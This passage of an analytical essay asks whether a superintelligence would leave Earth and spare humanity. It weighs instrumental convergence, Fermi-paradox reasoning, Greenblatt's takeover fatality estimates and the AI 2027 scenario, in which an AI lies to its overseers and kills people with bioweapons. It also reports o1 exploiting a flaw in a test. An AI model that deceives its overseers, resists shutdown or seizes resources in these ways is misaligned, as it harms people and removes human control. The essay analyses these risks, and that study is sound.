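| Mine and refine the planet | Run mines and refineries on Earth with human staff | Machines that do all the work and build more of themselves |
| Throw material into space | Launch aircraft with electromagnetic catapults | Catapults that reach Mercury's escape velocity, in vast numbers |
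| Beam power back | Send small amounts of power over short distances | Collectors that deliver a third of the sunlight's energy to Mercury |
| Make the probes | Draw up designs for self-copying factories | A working 30-gram machine that can copy itself from asteroid rock |
| Launch the probes | Send a spacecraft past the Sun at 0.06% of the speed of light | Launchers that reach at least 50% of the speed of light |

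Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a major government could plausibly start a small mining operation on Mercury with today's technology. But their plan needs a fully automated operation, so they assume that people can eventually automate any task and copy anything nature does. They allow "the next few millennia" for developing artificial intelligence and self-copying machines. A superintelligence might need far less time, but the 31 years start only once the machines exist and have reached Mercury.

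Leaving on a small scale wouldn't require any of this. One 35-tonne probe at half the speed of light has about as much kinetic energy as humanity uses in ten months, and an AI with no deadline could travel far more slowly. The hard part is arriving with a machine that can repair itself and build whatever it needs next, including computer chips.

### Living without Earth's industry

An AI could outthink humans long before it could do without their industry. It might become superintelligent on existing chips, but to replace them it would need mines, refineries, power stations and chip factories, and robots to run them all. If it started with a thousandth of the robots it needed and their number doubled every year, it would have enough after ten years. It would then have to set up a similar industry in space.

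Faster copying would shorten this timeline more than anything else. If robots could double in number every week, the ten years would become ten weeks, but that requires machines like the ones in Davidson and Hadshar's last stage. The AI would also have less to build if companies had already automated most of their factories for commercial reasons.

Human help could also save years. An AI could pay or persuade people to build what it needed, and buy launches instead of developing its own rockets. It might still have to wait for launch slots. Dina (2026) reports in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* that Starcloud's main difficulty is booking launches after SpaceX retires its Falcon 9 rocket in 2028.

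The AI could also run on slower chips. The most advanced chip factories depend on thousands of specialised suppliers. Older kinds of chip are far slower, but they need much simpler equipment and would be easier to make on an asteroid. If an intelligence explosion had made the AI's software a thousand times as efficient, it could run as well as before on chips a thousand times slower.

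## Would a superintelligence have reasons to leave Earth?

A superintelligence that could build its own industry in space would still need a reason to go there. Most people who expect it to go cite the solar system's energy and material, almost all of which is beyond Earth.

### Where the resources are

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued for decades that a superintelligence would have reasons to leave Earth. In *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022), he points out that space is hostile to humans but friendly to well-designed robots, and that the thin layer of Earth where life exists gets less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. The whole planet intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion, so a machine that captured a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output would have about 200,000 times as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

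He expects AIs to start with self-copying robot factories in the asteroid belt, then transform the rest of the solar system, then the galaxy, and within tens of billions of years the rest of the reachable universe.

His dates have varied. Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* reports a 2016 talk in which he predicted trillions of these factories by 2050 and a colonised galaxy a few million years later, though the headline merges the two predictions. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) quotes him as saying that AIs will start spreading this century, travelling by radio, and will cover the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years. The far edge of the galaxy is about 75,000 light years away. The AIs would have to average a quarter of the speed of light to reach it in 300,000 years, but only about 4% of the speed of light to reach it in two million.

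Schmidhuber also thinks that human-dominated history may end around 2040. He takes the time from the Big Bang to 2040, repeatedly divides it by four, and finds an important event near each resulting date, such as the origin of life or the first stone tools. He advises some skepticism about this pattern. It is weak evidence for 2040 because history has so many milestones that one can be found near almost any date.

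His other argument, made in BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, is that most beings are mainly interested in others like themselves, with whom they can compete or cooperate. Politicians watch other politicians and frogs watch other frogs, so he expects superintelligent AIs to care mostly about other superintelligent AIs.

That may be true, but it gives an AI no reason to leave, because at first all the other AIs will be on Earth too.

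The astronomer Martin Rees argued in *On the Future* (2018) that electronic minds wouldn't need an atmosphere and might prefer weightlessness, especially for building very large, light structures. Machines would therefore face fewer obstacles in space than people would, but they wouldn't necessarily be better off there than on Earth, because they would have no air or water to carry away their heat.

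### Companies that lose their owners

Hans Moravec's essay *The Age of Robots* (1993) gives a more detailed account of how machines might end up in space, starting with ordinary business. In it, robots do nearly all the work by about 2050, and taxes on robot companies fund a pension for everybody from birth. The companies obey people because their software contains a version of corporate law that they have no desire to break. But they still look for cheap sites, and they leave communities that tax them too heavily.

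Some of the cheapest sites are off the planet. In Platt's *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* interview, Moravec describes companies moving factories to the asteroid belt, which has plenty of minerals and no rules about pollution or noise. A small group of robots could build everything else using local ore and sunlight, then drop the finished products to Earth. People still control the parent companies in this scenario, so it is comparable to opening a factory abroad and doesn't amount to a superintelligence leaving Earth.

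Then a company goes bankrupt and leaves its research division in space with nobody in charge. Moravec calls the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

In this story, people send the machines into space to save money and then lose track of who is supervising them. The machines never decide to leave Earth. Many companies already plan to put AI chips in orbit, so this is a more believable route into space than machines suddenly wanting to go.

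Moravec's *Robot* (1999) adds humans who turn themselves into machines and leave Earth. A mailing-list post by Fehlinger (2001), *Re: Disquieting transhumanism*, quotes the main passages. In Moravec's scenario, Earth is reserved for people who stay human, and anyone who wants to become more than human must leave. The "ex-humans" live in space without compulsory laws, and faster minds absorb slower ones. A few flee to other stars, hoping they are too small to be worth chasing.

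Moravec also predicted that the machines would come back, although he is often remembered for predicting that they would leave. In his account, they compete for the material and sunlight around them and spread in every direction, including back towards Earth. He told Platt that humanity wouldn't last long after that, and he wrote in the book that the sheltered life on Earth "cannot last forever".

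### Turning inward

The serious hypothesis closest to the ending of *Her* comes from the futurist John Smart. In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), he proposed that advanced civilisations keep making their computers smaller, denser and more efficient until they end up in something like a black hole. Outside observers would see each civilisation's radio signals and other traces stop soon after machine intelligence took over.

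A fast mind has a good physical reason to stay compact, because its messages can't travel faster than light. Light takes about 0.04 seconds to travel the diameter of the Earth, 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, and roughly 10 to 35 minutes to reach the asteroid belt. To a mind that thought a million times as fast as a person, those delays would feel like 12 hours, two weeks, and 20 to 65 years.

Moravec also expected an inward turn, for a different reason. In his essay *Pigs in Cyberspace*, he argues that as robots spread, a shrinking share of their territory is undeveloped frontier, so success depends increasingly on making better use of what they already have. The geometry supports him. If the frontier is the outermost light year of a sphere, it makes up 27% of the volume when the radius is 10 light years but only 0.3% when the radius is 1,000, so most machines would live in the interior.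 Moravec says in Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* that the interior robots, surrounded by others, would have to compete by thinking and would gradually turn themselves into almost pure computer.

The main weakness in Smart's hypothesis is that his region of dense computing keeps growing at the edges. Using matter more efficiently doesn't remove the reason to want more of it, and if anything makes each additional tonne more valuable.

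An AI that entered a black hole, the destination Smart proposes, could not send results back out, and nobody knows how to compute inside one. Its departure could also destroy the Earth if it used the planet to make the black hole, which would be about 18 millimetres across.

### Expanding is not leaving

Schmidhuber, Moravec and Rees give reasons for an AI to expand into space, but none of those reasons supports the departure story's further claim that the AI would give up Earth.

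Unlike a person who emigrates, an AI can send a copy of itself elsewhere and keep running where it is. Samantha could hold 8,316 conversations at once, so she could presumably have left and also stayed with Theodore.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that everything an AI can reach in space is worth a million units to it and Earth is worth one. If it expands and keeps Earth, it has 1,000,001 units. If it expands and abandons Earth, it has 1,000,000. The difference is tiny, so even a weak reason to leave Earth alone could outweigh it. But there has to be such a reason, and the riches of space don't supply one. (Yudkowsky has a well-known argument, based on sunlight, that an AI wouldn't overlook even so small a share.)

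Earth is also most useful to an AI at the beginning. It has the chip factories, the power stations and the people who run them, and any computers in orbit would still depend on it for replacements. It also has the other AIs, which can be reached in a fraction of a second. Earth might become a minor site that an AI could give up with little loss, but only after decades of building in space. The operating systems in *Her* leave within weeks of their big changes, when any AI that still ran on ordinary hardware would benefit most from staying.

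Schmidhuber makes an argument that doesn't depend on any particular AI's goals. In *AI and the (Really) Big Picture* (2023), he says that most AIs will have to go where the resources are to make more and bigger AIs, and that those that don't "won't have an impact". His reasoning, in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, is that users will give AIs many different goals, and that physics and the supply of resources will decide which goals help their AIs to multiply.

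This is natural selection, and it could result in most AIs living in space even if hardly any wanted to go. If 99 of 100 AIs stayed on Earth and never multiplied, while the other went to the asteroid belt and its population doubled every year, there would be about a million AIs in space after 20 years. That would be more than 99.99% of all AIs. Schmidhuber's prediction would have come true, yet people on Earth might not have noticed a departure.

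The argument requires many competing AIs, because a single dominant AI could stop others from copying themselves. Schmidhuber expects a great variety of AIs, but in the same interview he described the likelihood of a human-level AI becoming massively superhuman within hours or days as "high for the next few decades". One reader commented that these two views are hard to reconcile, because the first AI to improve that fast might take over before it had any competitors. Another replied that the world is big and that an AI with no robots could run into many practical problems.

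### What the AI is trying to do

Energy and matter are useful for almost any ambitious goal, so very different AIs might all try to acquire them. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. It makes expansion fairly likely for an AI with a goal that has no upper limit, but whether the AI also gives up Earth depends on what the goal is:

| What the AI is trying to do | Would it expand into space? | Would it give up Earth? |
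|---|---|---|
| Make as much as possible of some product | Yes | No, because Earth is more raw material |
| Complete tasks for its users | Only if it needed more computing power | No, because its users live there |
| Learn as much as it can | Yes | Not while Earth had anything left to teach it |
| Stop people from switching it off | Probably | Perhaps, if going were safer than staying |
| Let people run their own affairs | Perhaps | Yes, if it thought its presence interfered |

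Only the last two rows lead to anything like the departure story. An AI in the fourth row has other options, such as disarming people or hiding, so it would leave only if it judged flight to be the best one. The fifth row is close to the vanishing benevolent superintelligence that Yudkowsky hoped for in 2008. An AI like that would leave because it cared about people, rather than because it had outgrown them.

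Which row is most likely? Developers don't write a goal into a modern AI. They reward it for some behaviour and not for other behaviour, and it ends up with whatever tendencies this strengthens. The leading models of 2026 learn from human writing and then from tasks that people set, so they could plausibly end up with goals tied to those tasks, such as finishing the job, getting a high score or pleasing the user. An AI with such goals would have no more wish to leave Earth than a chess program has to leave the board. (This isn't necessarily good news. An AI that wants high scores might find ways to get them that people would hate.)

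Training could also produce an AI that has stranger goals and merely appears helpful while that serves them. Even Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, thought it was probably wrong about its AI's particular goal. Anyone confident that a superintelligence will want to go to space is claiming to know much more about its goals than Lifland did.

Schmidhuber (2024) argues in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* that AIs free to set their own goals will become smarter than AIs without that freedom. He thinks the most capable AIs won't be the ones trained to imitate people. His laboratory has built small systems that set their own goals by inventing experiments to learn things they couldn't already predict. He expects their powerful successors to solve many human problems and then head for outer space, where nearly all the matter and energy is.

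So far, the evidence is mostly against him. The best AIs of 2026 gained their abilities largely by imitating human writing and practising on problems people chose. He could still be right about later AIs, since an AI that runs its own research has to choose its own questions.

Even a curious AI might stay on Earth, or at least leave part of itself behind. Schmidhuber expects some AIs to remain fascinated by life for as long as they don't fully understand it. He also thinks AIs can learn values much as children do. In The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, he says people can in principle teach an AI anything they can teach by demonstration, and gives the example of punishing a child who burns ants with a lens. If so, whether AIs care about staying depends partly on the people who train them.

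### Does the sky tell us anything?

If superintelligences usually spread through space, one from another civilization should perhaps have reached us by now. The physicist Enrico Fermi is said to have asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. People now call this the Fermi question or Fermi paradox.

*Self replicating probes in SETI* sets out the strongest version, which the physicist Frank Tipler developed from an earlier argument by Michael Hart. Tipler argued that any technological species will eventually build probes that copy themselves, because this way of exploring the galaxy takes the fewest resources. Since nobody has found such a probe in the solar system, he concluded that there are no other technological species. The paper calls his argument "powerful and cogent".

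The argument is largely about AI. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) describes a self-copying probe as a collection of machines, including a slow assembler that refines local material and a large factory that makes the next probes. Running them would require an AI far more capable than those of 2012.

The silence is surprising because a civilisation could fill the galaxy in a small fraction of the galaxy's age. The galaxy is more than 10 billion years old, and even on the slower of Schmidhuber's schedules, filling it takes about two million years. If a civilisation had started to expand at a random moment in those 10 billion years, the chance that it would still be expanding today, rather than having finished already, is about 1 in 5,000.

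Still, the observation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because no telescope could find one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram self-copying machines in the asteroid belt. A probe that had built trillions of factories would be much easier to detect, though.

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord identified a deeper problem with how people usually estimate the number of civilisations. People multiply several factors together, such as the share of planets on which life begins, and use a single best guess for each, even though some of these guesses could be wrong by a huge amount.

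The paper's simplest example multiplies nine factors to get the chance of a civilisation at any given star. Each factor is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 0.2. If every factor has its average value of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations, and an empty one would be practically impossible. But if the nine values are drawn at random from their ranges, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few low values can make the product tiny. The average number of civilisations stays high because other draws give thousands.

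"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses more realistic ranges for the uncertain factors in the Drake equation. After taking into account that we have seen no sign of aliens, it puts the chance that we are alone in the galaxy between 53% and 99.6%. An empty sky is therefore roughly what we should have expected, and it needs no special explanation, such as AIs always vanishing.

Some more invented numbers show how much this matters for Smart's hypothesis. Suppose someone thinks superintelligences are equally likely to expand visibly or to turn inward, and that there is a 50% chance that civilisations are common in our galaxy. The silence rules out one of the four combinations, in which civilisations are common and their AIs expand. The other three are equally likely, and the AIs turn inward in two of them, so the chance of an inward turn rises from 50% to 67%. If the initial chance that civilisations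 are common were only 10%, the silence would raise the chance of an inward turn to just 53%.

Robin Hanson and three co-authors went further in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), arguing that the universe may already be filling up with expanding civilisations. Small stars can shine for trillions of years, so if intelligent life has to get through several very unlikely steps, most of it should appear long after today, which makes our early arrival odd. They explain this by proposing that expanding civilisations will soon occupy the available space and prevent new ones from evolving, so only early species like ours get the chance.

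We might not see an expanding civilisation coming, because if it expands fast, it arrives soon after its own light. If a civilisation a billion light years away expanded at half the speed of light, its first light would reach us after a billion years and its machines after two billion, ignoring the expansion of the universe. We would have a billion years to notice it. At 90% of the speed of light, we would have only about 110 million years. Because we see no such civilisations, Hanson and his co-authors infer that they must expand fast. They estimate that these civilisations control 40–50% of the universe's volume now, and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

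The model isn't evidence that superintelligences expand, because it assumes that some civilisations do and works out the consequences. It also depends on planets around small stars being suitable for life. If they mostly aren't, humans didn't appear especially early and the model has less to explain.

The silence is evidence against the view that civilisations are common in our galaxy and that their AIs usually expand in ways we could see. It is much weaker evidence against expansion by an AI from Earth, which might be the first in the region. Schmidhuber now thinks this is possible. The silence also doesn't suggest that AIs tend to destroy their makers, since an AI that did so and then expanded would be just as visible as one that expanded and left its makers unharmed.

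Astronomical observations are even less help in judging whether machines abandon their home planets. If astronomers found a distant galaxy full of machines, they could not tell from Earth whether one small planet in it was still inhabited, or by whom.

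## Would departing machines leave humans unharmed?

An AI that could reach the rest of the solar system would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth alone. Many people find this reassuring, reasoning that space is so large and Earth so small that a superintelligence has no need to take the one planet where people live.

Yudkowsky answered them in 2024 in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's energy. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, was $77. Yudkowsky argued that a loss being too small for Arnault to notice doesn't mean he would give you the money, and that the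 same reasoning applies to an AI and Earth's sunlight.

He could spend $77 on a biscuit if he wanted it. But even if he spent his whole fortune at random, $77 at a time, he could pay for only about 2.2 billion things. There are far more possible things than that, so he would probably spend nothing on any particular one.

This refutes one step in the hopeful argument, which is all Yudkowsky meant it to do. An AI wouldn't have a reason to spare people just because doing so would take few resources. It doesn't follow that an AI would care nothing about people. Yudkowsky believes that too, but he defends it on other grounds. The amount of resources still matters, because it determines how much an AI would have to care about people to spare them. The comparison is also a little unfair to the optimists, since people would be asking to keep something they already have, and there is only one Earth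 to ask for.

Yudkowsky also doesn't think that people could pay for their sunlight through trade. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but the law assumes that both countries will continue to exist. Horses had no such guarantee when cars arrived. Suppose a horse's work is worth $3 a day and its hay and stable cost $5. Even if the horse has a comparative advantage in some job, its owner saves $2 a day by getting rid of it. Similarly, people might do useful work for an AI and still be worth less to it than the land and sunlight they need.

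An AI with modest goals might take a few gigawatts of power and stop. Yudkowsky replies that if an OpenAI model escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call that a failure and build another one. So even if one AI left peacefully, that would tell people little about what the next would do.

He also thinks training AIs on hard problems makes them relentless. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. It found a flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the program and had it print the answer. This is reasonable evidence that such training produces persistence. It's weaker evidence that an AI would try to take all the sunlight, because an AI can be very persistent about a task and still stop when it has the answer.

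### Taking both

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the same disagreement mathematically. The paper is partly a reply to Frank Tipler, who had asserted that powerful AIs will leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant.

In the model, the universe consists of separate regions, and an agent chooses what to do in each. Its actions can use up resources and produce new ones, and it can use resources from one region for actions in another. The agent scores each region's final state and picks the plan with the highest total score. It is indifferent to a region if it gives that region the same score whatever happens there.

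Some actions pay for themselves. A solar panel takes energy to build but later returns more than it took. The paper calls a plan like this a "cheap lunch" and proves three theorems about regions that offer one:

1. If the agent is indifferent to the region and has the resources to begin, at least one of its best plans interferes there. (Leaving the region alone may be equally good.)
2. If the new resources also make a better result possible elsewhere, every best plan interferes.
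3. This remains true if the agent cares slightly about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is bigger than anything at stake for it there.

A universe with two regions, Earth and space, shows how this works. Suppose an AI cares only about how much energy it ends up with. Building collectors in space costs 1,000 units and returns 1,000,000. Stripping Earth costs 3 units and returns 10. (All of these figures are invented.)

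| Plan | Net gain |
|---|---|
| Take neither | 0 |
| Take Earth only | 7 |
| Take space only | 999,000 |
| Take both | 999,007 |

The AI takes both, and it would still do so if space offered a trillion units.

The AI would leave people alone if they resisted so well that stripping the planet required 12 units instead of 3, because it would then lose 2 units by doing it. It would also leave them alone if it valued an undisturbed Earth at more than 7 units.

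Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that taking Earth's resources would require enough effort to deter a superintelligence. A square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds roughly another 100 million. People already get more energy out of this than they put in, so a superintelligence presumably could too. In their model, it would trade with people only as long as it gained more from trading than from taking what they have.

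Caring about a region may not protect it either. In the paper's toy example, each region is a string of 0s and 1s, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can burn a digit to get energy, or use energy to change one. If it doesn't care about a region, it burns nearly everything there. If it does care, it turns what it can into 1s and burns the rest, which doesn't protect residents who liked the region as it was. An agent that wanted the residents to get what they liked would behave differently.

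The theorems are hard to dispute, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the mathematics isn't difficult, but it is less clear that the model describes real AIs. Its agent always finds the best plan, always tries to maximise a fixed score, and stands outside the universe it acts on. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to a gap in the wider argument. Most people sometimes pursue money or power, but that is a much weaker tendency than pursuing them so far that everybody else permanently loses control. Predicting that AIs will go that far requires a further argument. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but suggests that the idea may not help much in predicting what an AI will do.

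### How little concern would be enough?

Christiano, who has argued with Soares about this at length, thinks the tiny share makes people more likely to survive. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. Sparing people would mainly delay the AI, since industry would have to grow a little more slowly to keep Earth liveable, and he estimated the delay at closer to a month than a year. If the loss is that small, even a very weak preference for or against human survival would decide whether the AI spared people.

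Christiano finds it strange to be confident that an AI would be a million times less kind than people are. People spend far more than a trillionth of the world's yearly income, or about $100, on protecting wild places and on avoiding harm to creatures they hardly care about. Humans are also the only known example of minds this intelligent, and they care at least slightly about what weaker beings want. AI companies train their models on human writing and reward them for acting considerately.

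Soares replied that an AI could care a little about people in many ways, most of which would turn out badly. It might keep humans but alter them to suit its own taste, or grant their wishes so carelessly that they ruined themselves. Christiano answered that someone who tries to help a creature and sees that it hates the help will usually try something else. By the end of the exchange, Soares thought it somewhat more likely than before that an AI would keep people in a warped form instead of killing them.

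Competition might also gradually eliminate small amounts of kindness. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* points out that AIs may build many generations of successors before any of them is secure enough to act on a minor preference. AIs that use no resources on people would have an advantage. If kindness takes only a billionth of an AI's resources, that advantage is tiny, so this worry is serious mainly when the AIs are in a close race.

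An AI might also spare people out of caution. *Time to think about ASI constitutions* argues that a superintelligence can't be sure it isn't in a simulation or being watched by aliens, so it might preserve life on Earth as a precaution that takes few resources. Suppose it sees a one-in-a-million chance that some observer will reward it for sparing people, and the reward is worth a thousandth of everything it could otherwise get. The expected reward is then a billionth of that total, which is about what it might give up by sparing them. But the AI could equally imagine an observer who rewards it for doing the opposite. The argument works only if observers who want people spared are more likely than those who are cruel, or who don't care about people and would reward something else.

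People could try to strike such bargains before an AI becomes too powerful to need them. MacAskill told Wiblin that companies should train superintelligent AIs to be very risk averse and pay them for their work, and that society should create institutions through which people can make credible contracts with them. Suppose an AI would get 90% of the satisfaction it could ever have from 1% of the solar system. It would rather accept a guaranteed 1% than attempt a takeover with an 80% chance of success, if failure left it with nothing. This seems a better plan than hoping for aliens, but it requires training to produce the right attitude to risk and the AI to keep its promises once nobody can enforce them.

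### Greenblatt's estimate

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated how many people would die if AIs acting against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power. He expected about half of all people to die and gave a 25% chance of human extinction. He called the notes low-effort and very speculative, but they explain each step clearly enough for others to dispute it.

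He gave an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared slightly or because someone else would reward them for it. He then allowed a 15–20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, which leaves about a 70% chance that it exists and works. People could die in three ways:

- Industrial growth could make Earth unliveable. Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that this kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.
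- The AIs could actively want to kill people, or do something to them that is as bad. He gave this an 8% chance of causing mass deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction.
- The takeover itself could be violent. If industry doesn't wipe people out, he expected this to kill about 25% of them on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

The three routes to extinction have a combined probability of roughly 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expected about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to about half.

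The result depends heavily on how likely the machines are to care even slightly about people. One reader accepted the structure of the argument but could not put that chance above 10–15%. If it is 12%, and slight concern is enough 85% of the time, it would protect people from industrial growth in only about 10% of cases. Nobody has a good way to measure whether this reader's estimate or the original one is closer to the truth.

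Greenblatt gave several reasons why a small motive might fail. An impatient AI might care a great deal about a month's delay. Several AIs might be in an industrial race that they couldn't agree to slow down. Or the AI might never get round to acting on the motive, as people and organisations often neglect very minor priorities.

Survival could also be grim. A weak motive to keep people alive might lead an AI to house them in a shelter while it boiled the oceans, or to scan their brains and run them as software, which might take only a trillionth of its resources. Even if it preserved the whole planet, people would have lost control of their future, unlike the humans at the end of *Her*.

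### Earth comes first

All of these estimates compare Earth with everything an AI might eventually own, but an AI on Earth doesn't own any of that yet. In the two-region example, the first collectors in space require 1,000 units of energy. If the AI starts with 10 units and doubles its supply every year, it needs seven years on Earth before it has enough energy to build them.

It would therefore need land, electricity and cooling water when it was least able to get them elsewhere. An AI that withdrew into a virtual world would have the same needs, as *Wouldn’t AI only care about the digital realm?* explains on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

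Rivals would make the early years more dangerous. An AI with no competitors would lose almost nothing by taking an extra month to reach space. But if two AIs' industries both double once a year, and one pauses for a month to protect people, the other ends up 6% larger. If they double every week, which would require machines nobody has built, the other ends up about 20 times as large. Christiano considered conflict between AIs the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover.

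People are also most dangerous to an AI while it still depends on their power stations. They could switch it off or build a competitor. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and that the second might be a real threat to the first.

The risk that people will build a rival gives an AI a strong reason to disarm them, but the AI could do that without killing them. It could control the chip factories, inspect every large computer and let people carry on with most of their lives. Guarding one planet would take very little of a mature AI civilisation's resources, but the AI would have to keep a presence on Earth. If it left entirely, it would have to accept the risk that people would build a rival.

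### Two endings, both in space

The two endings of *AI 2027* show how little we can infer about what happens to people from an AI's move into space. The story branches when OpenBrain, a fictional company, has to decide whether to slow down over fears that its AI has developed the wrong goals.

In the first ending, it races on. Its next AI secretly serves the goals of the one before, and later agrees with an equally untrustworthy Chinese AI to create a joint successor, called Consensus-1. At first, diseases disappear, nearly everyone has a luxurious income, and robots fill special industrial zones around the world. By early 2030 the zones are full, along with large parts of the ocean. The AI builds around people for about three months, finds them too much of an obstacle, and kills almost all of them with biological weapons. Its robots spread through the solar system only after that. By 2035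 they have launched trillions of tonnes of material into orbit around the Sun and covered Earth with data centres and laboratories.

The AI in this story puts off space travel for years because waiting loses it only a sliver of the reachable universe, while moving too early might give people a chance to stop it. Sparing humanity would probably have required a shorter delay. The AI accepts a delay for its own safety but not for people, because it doesn't value them, which is Yudkowsky's point about the $77. According to a note in the scenario, the AI could take material from Mercury and the asteroids instead if Earth were special to it.

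In the second ending, OpenBrain's oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers catch the AI lying, shut it down and build new models whose reasoning they can read. These lead to Safer-4, a superintelligence that does what its overseers want. China's AI is still untrustworthy, and it secretly offers to betray China. The two AIs divide the resources of space, and the Chinese one, which doesn't care about Earth, lets Safer-4 do as it likes there. By 2030, rockets are carrying people to settle the solar system.

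In the second ending, an AI that is indifferent to humanity gives up Earth because another AI, at least as strong, wants the planet for people and can bargain for it. This fits Greenblatt's idea that someone else might offer an AI something in return for human survival, though in this ending the offer comes from an AI that humans built properly.

Neither ending is evidence about what real AIs will do. Kokotajlo and his co-authors explain in a note to *AI 2027* that the second was harder to write because it had to lead from a bad situation to a good outcome. In that ending, a small committee controls the AIs and so has enormous power over everyone else, which survival figures don't reflect. In both endings, the machines expand into space while keeping control of Earth.

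### If the AI cares about people

An AI that really wanted people to do well wouldn't need a large solar system to look after them. MIRI calculates that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive needs roughly 800 gigawatts. That is about 0.0005% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing food takes much more, because crops store only a small part of the light they receive, but plenty of sunlight would still be left over.

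A superintelligence would have little reason to leave Earth, since copies of it could work in space while it stayed. If it left suddenly, people might no longer know how to run hospitals, power grids and food deliveries. They would also still know how to build another superintelligence, and the next one might harm them.

A superintelligence that wanted to look after people might still step back if they asked it to, or if it thought they were becoming too dependent. In the second ending of *AI 2027*, some people worry that merely asking the AI for guidance would let it decide humanity's future. But an AI that wanted to give people more independence could hand over its work gradually, teach them to do it, and remain available in an emergency. It would have little reason to vanish overnight, as the operating systems do in *Her*.

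## How much can a story tell us about the future?

People usually encounter the departure story's five claims together, in a film or a novel. This probably makes them more convincing, because people often find a detailed story more believable than a vague one. But each added detail could be false, so adding one can never make a story more likely.

### Why details persuade people

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described an imaginary woman called Linda to 142 students. She was outspoken, had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. The students had to choose whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, which can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction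 fallacy.

Professional forecasters did no better. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations during 1983, and their average answer was 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would both invade Poland and suspend relations with the US, and their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high.

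Each forecaster saw only one version. Some of the first group may not have thought of Poland, in which case their mistake was a lack of imagination and the second group had good reason to give a higher number. Even so, the forecasters gave the higher probability to the version that required more things to happen.

Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. In another experiment, 171 students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked the likelihood of what the police might find. One possibility was that he had killed an employee, and half the students were also given a motive, which was to stop the employee talking to the police. Of the students given the motive, 50% ranked the killing as more likely than drug addiction, compared with 23% of the others. "The AI left because it had outgrown us" adds a motive to "the AI left" in the same way. It feels more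 likely because it explains the event, even though it rules out every other reason an AI might have for leaving.

People can learn to avoid the mistake, at least partly. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students which statement about Linda they would bet on to win $10, the share who got it wrong fell to 56%. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% got it wrong in one version of the test.

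Just imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment in which 97 students were asked, before the 1976 US presidential election, to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory was more likely than the others did. Some students also had to explain the result they imagined, but this made no further difference, so Carroll concluded that an event seems more likely when it is easier to picture.

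In a second experiment, 93 students made predictions about a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would play in a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record.

A film shows its viewers events they would otherwise have to imagine. It seems reasonable to expect that watching Samantha leave makes a departure feel more likely, though neither of Carroll's experiments used a film.

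### Multiplying the claims

When each of the five claims had an 80% chance, the whole story came out at about 33%. With 50% for each claim, again assuming that the earlier ones are true, it comes out much lower:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%

Like the 80%, the 50% is there only to show the arithmetic.

The words "assuming that the earlier ones are true" matter because the claims depend on each other. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a superintelligence acts on its own goals, and a 50% chance that it wants to leave if it does. If it would never want to leave otherwise, the overall chance that it wants to leave is 25%. Multiplying the overall chances of the two claims, 50% and 25%, would give a 12.5% chance that both are true. The correct figure is 25%, because any superintelligence that wants to leave is already acting on its own goals. Dependence can also lower a probability. For example,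 a fast takeoff might reduce people's chance of coming through unharmed.

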